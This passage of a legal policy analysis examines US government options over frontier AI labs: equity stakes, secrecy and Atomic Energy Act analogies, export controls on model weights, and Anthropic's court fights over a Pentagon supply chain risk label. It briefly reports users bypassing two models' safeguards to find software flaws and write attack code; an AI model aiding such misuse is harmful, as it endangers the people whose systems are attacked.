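The leading American case concerns AIG, an insurer that nearly collapsed in September 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend it up to $85 billion in return for high interest and 79.9 percent of the company. The board accepted, and the government replaced AIG's chief executive. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for tens of billions of dollars on behalf of the shareholders.

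In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had broken the law by demanding shares in AIG in return for a loan. The Federal Reserve Act let the central bank make emergency loans and charge interest, but in his view it did not let the bank demand ownership. He called the shares an illegal exaction, meaning property the government obtains without legal authority. The consent of AIG's board did not make the deal legal, because officials could not bargain for something the law did not let them take. He awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, and its shareholders would probably have been left with nothing.

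In 2017 the Federal Circuit threw out Wheeler's finding against the government in *Starr International Co. v. United States*, without deciding whether the exchange was lawful. It held that the claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, because any harm to shareholders came through the company. AIG had decided in 2013 not to sue, after the government sold its last shares at a profit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

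A lab's investors could face the same obstacle if the government demanded new shares in exchange for a loan. The company itself could sue, but its directors would have agreed to the deal, and the government might have chosen some of them by then. Even a successful claim might bring no money if the company would have failed without the loan.

The Federal Reserve could not repeat the AIG loan today. Congress changed the law in 2010 so that emergency lending must go through programs open to many borrowers, and a program designed to save one lab would not qualify. An administration would need a new law or a very broad interpretation of an existing one, such as the Defense Production Act.

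H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would bar any purchase under the Act that left the federal government with 15 percent or more of a company. Before buying shares, officials would have to report to Congress that the company could not raise more equity from private investors "on commercially reasonable terms". They would then have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible. They would also have to send Congress the investment documents within ten days of the investment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

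The condition on private capital would rule out nearly any share purchase from the leading labs while private investors are eager to fund them. After a market crash, the condition would allow a purchase, but only below the 15 percent limit. Even the Pentagon's entire request for DPA programs in fiscal year 2027, about $30.4 billion, would buy only about 3.6 percent of OpenAI at its March valuation. The bill's limits would not apply to shares bought under other laws.

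### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that a company can freely refuse such a deal. NOTUS observes that AI companies depend on the government for regulatory and logistical help, and Techdirt describes the proposed stakes as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. Supporters can answer that OpenAI raised the idea itself and that Intel received $8.9 billion, although the Intel example is weakened by the fact that most of that money was already due to the company as grants.

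Ownership also gives the government a reason to favor the companies it owns. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion lab would be worth $60 billion, giving officials a financial incentive to help that lab grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). This would create a conflict of interest if the same officials had to decide whether to stop a dangerous training run. Sanders's bill partly addresses this by barring commissioners from owning AI shares or taking jobs at the companies for five years afterward. But the government itself would still benefit from a rising share price, since the fund's payouts would depend on it.

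Buntz reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, predicted that "nobody is going to trust" an American AI company partly owned by its government, and compared this to American distrust of China's Huawei. Intel warned its investors that the government's stake could hurt its sales abroad. A defender of such stakes could reply that foreign customers already face the risk of American export controls and DPA orders. For a joint project, the damage could be worse than lost sales, because partner governments would have to rely on a lab partly owned by the project's most powerful member.

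### Committing a lab to a joint project

If the government accepted 5 percent of OpenAI, its votes would not elect any directors, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. With a special share like the one in U.S. Steel, the government could block either company from selling its model weights abroad, but it could not force the board to sign an agreement to put them into an international project.

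The directors could choose to agree. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That gives them more freedom than most boards to join a project for the sake of safety. If the project paid a reasonable fee, a court would probably defer to their judgment. If they gave the weights away, other investors would sue, and the directors would have to show that the gift served the company's purpose. Merging the lab into the project would generally also need approval from holders of a majority of the voting shares.

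A majority stake would let the government replace directors who refused to cooperate. The remaining shareholders could still object that the new board had sacrificed the company to please its main owner. In a separate AIG case, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that fiduciary duties under Delaware law did not bind the New York Fed when it rescued the company under federal law. That ruling might protect the government from a shareholder suit, but it would not clearly protect the directors.

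Sanders's bill would free the government's directors from such suits, but it would be a poor basis for pooling because it forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competition between companies. Steering OpenAI and Anthropic into the same project would probably break that rule, so Congress would have to write an exception.

A government with money or computers to offer would do better to write the joint project into a contract with the lab. The lab could promise to deliver a copy of each new model to the project in return for the investment, and that promise would bind the lab even after the government sold its shares.

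## Can private AI research be declared secret?

A government that worries mainly about foreign spies may only want to stop a lab's researchers from publishing or selling what they know, and may not need any of the lab's shares. States usually do this through classification, in which officials label information secret, limit it to people with security clearances, and prosecute those who disclose it. In the United States, the ordinary classification system doesn't cover most of the information a private lab holds.

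The classification system rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Officials may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security, and its disclosure must threaten identifiable damage. A training method that a lab's staff invented with investors' money could meet the other conditions, but it fails the ownership and control condition. A president could not solve this by rewriting the order, because an executive order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself make it a crime for a private researcher to publish her own work.

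If a lab takes a government contract, officials can classify what it produces for them, and employees who need access to classified information must sign secrecy agreements. Courts enforce these agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

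Officials who obtained a copy of a lab's weights could also classify that copy. The classification would probably not bind the lab's own engineers, who made the original and never agreed to keep it secret.

### Secret patents

Congress has passed two laws that cover private work more directly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens applications, and the commissioner of patents shows the defense agencies any whose publication might harm national security. If an agency decides that it would, the commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. An order lasts one year, and the government can renew it a year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*.

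An inventor who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation. Once the patent office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent, inventors who obey can ask the agency to pay for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

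At the end of fiscal year 2017, 5,784 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office data published by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Officials had issued 132 new orders that year and canceled 28. Of the new ones, 39 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent secrecy, gives a more recent but less reliable total of 6,543, with 18 new John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. Either way, the power affects few inventors. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year and imposes secrecy on only about 50, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

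An AI lab can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, since the commissioner then has nothing to review. The lab loses little by not applying, because patents don't protect model weights, and a patent on a training method would normally require the lab to publish it. The Act would not apply whether the lab kept the method as a trade secret or posted it online.

### The nuclear package

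The Atomic Energy Act covers much more because its secrecy doesn't depend on an application or an official's decision. Congress passed the first version in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The 1946 law continued the strict wartime controls of the Manhattan Project, as Quist (2002), in *Security Classification of Information*, explains. It created a category called Restricted Data, which under the 1954 law covers:

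- the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that the law classifies it from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. A physicist who worked out a weapon design alone would be holding classified information. The data stays classified until officials remove it from the category.

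The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also made the federal government the only lawful owner of fissile material in the country and promised compensation to anyone who had to give some up. From 1954 companies could run reactors under license, but they had to lease their fuel from the government until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons and revoked existing ones, with compensation. Inventors had to report discoveries useful in producing or using nuclear material within 180 days, unless they had described them in a patent application. They therefore could not keep a discovery from the government by not applying for a patent, as AI labs can under the Invention Secrecy Act. The 1954 law also let the government license important civilian nuclear patents to other companies for a royalty.

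A small part of AI work may already fall under these rules. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act may well apply to AI models and could override state laws on nuclear risks. A model that could explain how to design a warhead might contain or produce Restricted Data. The Act would cover that nuclear information, but not the general method the lab used to train the model.

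### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known court test of born-secret law came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government claimed that the design was still Restricted Data and asked a federal court to stop publication.

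Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He doubted that the article would let an amateur build a bomb, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom to publish, while a mistaken ruling against the government might lead to a nuclear war that left nobody with any rights to exercise.

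The secret lasted about six more months. In May a researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter containing much of the same material. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

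The appeals court therefore never decided whether Warren was right. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls *United States v. Progressive* the only case in which a court directly addressed born-secret law. Warren's ruling binds no other court. A government lawyer defending a born-secret law for AI could cite his reasoning, but would also have to explain why an injunction would work better than it did in *Progressive*.

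### A laser process from Sydney

The government has also applied the nuclear rules to a company's commercial research. Silex Systems, a private firm in Sydney, developed a process for enriching uranium with lasers. USEC, an American enrichment company, paid for part of the work. The United States and Australia signed an agreement on the process in 1999, and the US Department of Energy classified parts of the technology as Restricted Data in 2001. Silex Systems kept its technology and later licensed it to General Electric.

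SILEX is a closer parallel to an AI lab than the magazine case. It shows that the US government can impose secrecy on a private company's technology without buying it or ending its commercial use. But the company had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to sell the process in the American nuclear industry. The arrangement also depended on the Australian government agreeing to protect the same information, since an American statute alone could hardly have stopped engineers in Sydney from disclosing it.

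### An AI secrets act

Congress could copy the nuclear package for AI. In outline, the law might look like this:

| Subject | Nuclear rule | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret information | Data on weapons and fissile material is born secret | Unpublished methods for training dangerous models are born secret | Researchers may not know which methods qualify |
| Reporting | Inventors report useful discoveries within 180 days | Labs report new methods to a federal office | Spies could find many labs' secrets in one place |
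| Material | The government owned all fissile material until 1964 | The government owns the most advanced chips and leases them out | Companies already own the chips and would want compensation |
| Patents | No patents on weapons inventions | No patents on secret methods | Labs can manage without patents |

The rule on material would be the most expensive to copy for AI. In 1946 the government had made nearly all the country's fissile material itself, so it had few owners to compensate. To apply the same rule to advanced chips, the government would have to buy them from some of the richest companies in the world.

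The secrecy rule would cost the Treasury less because labs could keep using their methods. Some labs might welcome it, since it would stop departing employees from taking methods to rivals. However, security clearances normally go only to American citizens, so a lab would have to keep its foreign researchers away from its most important work.

A nuclear physicist can usually tell when she is designing a weapon, but an AI researcher may not be able to, because the same improvement in training can produce a better translation tool or a better cyberweapon. If the law made "all data concerning advanced AI" secret, it would become a crime to publish thousands of ordinary papers. Congress could list particular methods instead, but foreign labs would then learn from the list which ones mattered.

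Congress could instead define secrets by their effect. For example, the law might cover any unpublished method that cuts the computing needed for a dangerous model by 90 percent. A researcher would learn that her method was secret only after running the experiment, and by then she might have discussed it with colleagues at several universities. This definition is still probably the best of the three if the law punishes only people who know the result.

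Mark and Scher suggest OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety frameworks as a starting point for defining which risks a safety law should target. Those documents describe dangerous capabilities in some detail, so they would help Congress define "dangerous model", but they wouldn't help it identify the research that leads to one.

### Work already published or held abroad

Suppose a lab in California discovered such a method in March and kept it secret under the act, and a university group in Toronto found the same method in June and posted it online. If the act had no exception for public information, American researchers could go to prison for discussing a paper that foreign competitors could read. An exception would prevent this, but the secrecy would then end in June, having delayed the lab's rivals by only three months.

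Secrecy can still delay rivals by a few months or years. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists led by Leo Szilard agreed among themselves to withhold some results. One unpublished paper showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, decided it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, but could not get enough of it. Mark and Scher cite this history to argue that secrecy can slow a dangerous technology even though much of the underlying science is public.

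The example of Szilard and his colleagues supports keeping selected results private more than it supports a born-secret law. They didn't need a statute to do it, and the German error was partly luck. A born-secret law for AI could not recover the many methods that researchers have already published, or the weights that people around the world have downloaded. It might protect a few recent advances inside American labs, as long as Chinese labs didn't find them independently.

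### Stopping publication in advance

American judges presume that a prior restraint, a court order that forbids someone to publish, violates the First Amendment. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

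Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test to an AI secrets act. A secrecy label restrains nobody until the government enforces it, so the constitutional dispute would begin when officials asked a judge to block a particular paper. Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of danger. As of September 2025, they knew of no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the atomic bomb's.

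The government could present more evidence now. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models after reports that users could bypass their safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. But that evidence concerns finished models. It is less relevant to the harm from publishing a training method, which a reader would still need a large data center and months of work to exploit. The government would therefore have more trouble showing that the harm is "immediate" than that it is "irreparable".

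Prosecutors could charge the researcher after publication, which would avoid the special rule against prior restraints. But a public trial could reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that officials often drop leak cases or handle them through internal discipline for this reason.

If officials mainly fear that labs will release dangerous models, a licensing law would be easier to defend than declaring the research secret. Licensing can also be a prior restraint, but courts allow it with the right safeguards, including clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify each refusal.

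### Is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed a license to publish it internationally. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that the program's source code, the form programmers write and read, was speech.

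A divided appeals court agreed in 1999, ruling that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and judges too little power to review their decisions. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules, and that panel never ruled. Like *Progressive*, *Bernstein* may therefore persuade later judges but does not bind them.

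Later appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but also considered what the code does. In 2001, one court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not its ideas.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write, discuss and teach algorithms. Nobody reads weights as an argument, so they resemble the machine-readable version of a program. Courts seem most likely to agree, though developers who publish weights for others to study would have a reasonable counterargument. A secrecy law would therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered weights than if it covered papers about algorithms, although a foreign lab could learn a great deal from either.

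### The case for narrow secrets

Defenders of born-secret law argue, as Warren did about the hydrogen bomb, that citizens can debate a weapon without knowing how to build it. A law that covered only, say, the exact settings that let a lab train a dangerous model cheaply would leave people free to criticize the lab, the president and AI policy in general. Defenders could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court accepted that national security could justify restricting speech with a peaceful purpose and upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to groups that the government had designated as terrorists.

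Morland replied that technical facts matter to political debate. He complained in 2005 that born-secret law covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, so the First Amendment doesn't apply to the one policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. The same objection applies to AI. If a lab claims its new model is safe, outside researchers may need to know how the lab trained it to check the claim. If officials can classify the training method, they can also hide their own mistakes in judging it.

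The argument for narrow secrets is strong for employees who have signed secrecy agreements and a short list of methods with an obvious dangerous use. It is much weaker against a professor who makes a discovery without government help and wants to publish it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research more than commercial research. A law aimed at commercial labs would therefore have the best chance of surviving in court, but it would leave the Toronto problem unsolved.

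### Export controls on weights

Export controls can limit who receives a technology without making the research secret at home. A company may keep and use its technology but needs a license before sending it abroad or, in some cases, sharing it with a foreign national in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls for civilian technology with military uses.

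In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

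Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. A new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally removed it along with the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The replacement restricts chips for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but has no general license requirement for weights.

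The government had meanwhile used export licensing to restrict two models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and applied to every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws found this way were minor ones that other public models could also find.

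On 26 June, Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos for selected organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the department's fear of such use, but no precedent for using that regulation to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

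The government's main legal problem was that users never received the models, but sent questions over the internet and got answers back. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider didn't transfer the software or the technology behind it. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests some members thought it lacked that power.

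The department could answer that access can amount to a transfer. A foreign lab can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court a reason to dismiss the case without deciding the question.

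A letter about the weights themselves would be much easier to defend. Someone who receives the weights gets the working technology, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign national access to them is probably a release the rules cover. So even without the January 2025 rule, the government could probably stop a lab from sending unpublished weights to a foreign partner. It would have more trouble with weights the lab had already published, because the export rules generally exempt published software and technology.

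## How would a company's challenge play out in American courts?

The best recent evidence comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026. Both challenged the label "supply chain risk" and arose from the same contract dispute, but Anthropic won one and lost the other.

### From contract talks to two lawsuits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all of these limits except those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

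On 24 February Pete Hegseth threatened the company with either the supply chain label or a Defense Production Act order. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men gave their orders on social media.

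Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. The 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to Lawfare, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest and acted at once. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received one written determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

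Anthropic needed two lawsuits because challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The section 3252 case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.

### The two rulings

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
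|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk covers | Sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
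| When the company should get a hearing | Before the penalty | Afterward was soon enough |
| Milder measures | Nothing showed that Hegseth had considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable |
| Outcome | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The designation remains in force |

The two statutes' different wording explains much of the split, and each court could be right about its own statute. Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as hacking, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that section 3252 suggests hostile intent. But he held that section 4713 depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why, as National Law Review explains. On that reading, Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

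The judges disagreed about retaliation because they interpreted the same negotiations differently, not because of the wording. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic took the dispute public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin thought nobody would write that to a suspected saboteur, and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the continued talks showed that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms, not its advocacy.

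Lin had stronger evidence of retaliation because Anthropic was also challenging the social media orders in her court. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Trump had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. A lab would have a harder case if officials worded their statements and orders more carefully.

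The two courts also approached the technical risk differently. Anthropic had shown that it could not change or shut off a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the government stopped claiming otherwise. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic could train restrictions into a model before delivery. MeriTalk reported that Katsas worried a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

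### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought section 4713 did not cover Anthropic. The words "or otherwise manipulate" end a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Henderson therefore limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She argued that the majority's reading effectively removed the statute's references to hostile and deceptive conduct.

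She also objected to the power this reading gives the defense secretary. He could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction he disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith. The contractor would have to accept his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. At the May hearing, she had already called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

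Henderson's reading fits most of the list, although "extract data" gives the majority some support because a person can extract data without malice. Her warning about the consequences is hard to dismiss because, as National Law Review notes, the majority's reading would let the government designate a software company merely for being able to cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts seldom grant such requests, but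 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. A petition to the Supreme Court would normally come after the D.C. Circuit rules on the request.

### Excluding a supplier and seizing a company

In these cases, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier. It did not force the company to work or seize its property, so neither court decided whether it could. Even Judge Lin left the military free to stop using Claude.

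A lab resisting seizure would ask a judge for less than Anthropic did. In its April *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit stressed that suspending Anthropic's designation would force the military to keep using "an unwanted vendor" during a war. An order blocking a seizure would only leave the lab with its owners. The government would still argue that the war effort needed the model, but it could not object that a judge had chosen its supplier.

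One claim Anthropic lost in California could matter more in a seizure case. The company cited *Youngstown* to argue that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to ban its products across the government. Lin rejected this because Anthropic mentioned the relevant purchasing statutes only in passing. She cited *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Truman claimed no statutory authority for seizing the steel mills, but a president seizing a lab would probably cite several statutes, and the lab would have to show which condition of each one he had broken.

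### The emergency motion

Suppose the president orders the commerce secretary to take over a lab's data center. The lab would sue the secretary, as the steel companies did, because courts are very reluctant to give orders to a president. It would ask for a temporary restraining order the same day and a preliminary injunction soon afterward. Anthropic waited 17 days for its preliminary injunction in California. In Washington, it asked for a stay, which suspends an official's decision and is judged by a similar test. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to deny that request.

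The two sides would first dispute whether money could repair the harm to the lab. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's losses were partly irreparable, because the company could not recover them from the government even if it won. But a seized lab can usually sue for compensation, so the government would argue that compensation was enough. The lab's best answer is that money cannot undo the disclosure of its secrets.

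The judge would then weigh the harm to the lab against the harm to the government and the public. Companies often lose to the military at this step. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions that a trial judge had placed on the Navy's use of sonar in training to protect whales and other marine mammals. It held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in an active conflict.

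### Deference on national security

The government would also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress passed a law in 2024 banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the law restricted speech but accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. The justices gave substantial deference to Congress's prediction, so they did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

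A lab would answer that the Court in *TikTok* was deferring to Congress as well as the president, and that the law in that case dealt with a company under a foreign adversary's control. The decision would therefore help the government most if Congress had passed a law on seizing AI labs, and much less if the president relied on an old statute to take over an American company.

Judges also tend to defer to officials more on facts than on what a law means. They may accept an official's estimate of what Chinese spies could steal, but they can decide for themselves whether a data center is a "plant". Even on facts, officials can lose a judge's trust. Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but he dropped the claim from his next declaration a week later. In the order, Lin treated the change as evidence that the Pentagon's stated reasons were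 a pretext.

### Notice and secret evidence

The government can ask to show classified evidence to the judge but not the company. It did so in the *TikTok* case, but the Supreme Court said it relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that choice and wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the government's action was closer to a seizure. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. An AI lab could ask for the same, but it would have no general right to see classified evidence.

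A lab that proved only a lack of notice could win its case without getting its data center back. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had wrongly denied Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. The court nevertheless left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure.

Officials can also skip advance notice in a real emergency. Courts accept this when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money, because a warning would give the group time to move it. The government would argue that a lab with a day's warning could move its weights abroad or delete them. The Pentagon had a weaker argument for haste in Lin's court, because it controlled when to install any new version of Claude.

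### Money instead of an injunction

In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that courts have no basis to stop a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. A lab seeking an injunction should therefore challenge the government's authority first.

A lab that wanted both its property back and compensation would usually have to sue for the property first. The compensation claim would go to the Court of Federal Claims, which under 28 U.S.C. 1500 generally cannot hear a claim while the owner has another lawsuit pending over the same facts. The order also affects what the lab can argue, because it would tell the first court that the seizure was unlawful, while a takings claim in the second generally depends on officials having had authority to act.

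### Eight weeks and half an hour

The steel case moved very fast for American litigation. A judge refused to block the seizure the day after Truman ordered it, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case less than four weeks later. The companies still waited eight weeks for the final ruling, but they got the same mills back.

Officials could copy a model's weights before the lab's lawyers finished their first filing. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes and could be transferred in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second. If officials sent the file to another government the same day, an American judge would have little power to get it back.

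The lab may therefore do best to ask for a narrow order that bars officials from copying or examining the weights until a hearing but lets them guard the building. A judge who would hesitate to remove soldiers from a data center might grant that order, especially if the government said it had come only to prevent theft. If the government wanted to run the model itself, it would oppose the order, and the judge would have to address the main dispute within days.

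The lab could also sue before the seizure. A judge may find a vague threat too speculative to rule on, but a written demand with a deadline is much more concrete. Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days, so a lab would need its legal papers ready before such a demand arrived.

### Threats that never reach a judge

A company can win in court and still lose customers before the ruling. Before Lin's injunction in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Directors facing losses on that scale might accept the government's terms even if their lawyers expected to win.

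Officials can threaten a company without choosing the law they will use, which leaves the company with little to challenge. A threat intended to silence criticism is easier to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. That ruling may not help a company resist a demand for model weights, which is not obviously about speech.

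While the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stands, the Pentagon has a credible new threat. It could ask a lab to join a national project and treat a refusal as evidence of a supply chain risk. The lab would lose its Pentagon contracts, and other contractors would have to stop using its models in their work for the department. The Pentagon could do this without a court first deciding whether the Defense Production Act covers model weights.

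Anthropic's experience also shows that a company can refuse. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The threat of exclusion would be more dangerous to a lab that depended on military contracts, or to one that was running out of money and needed investors who disliked a fight with the government.

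## Does seizing a firm's property also capture its know-how?

A government that won a court case against a lab would get the lab's property, including its code, machines and model weights. It would not own the researchers, who may know things that are recorded nowhere else. The United States had the same problem a century ago, when it confiscated German chemical companies' American property and tried to build its own chemical industry from their patents.

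### The Alien Property Custodian

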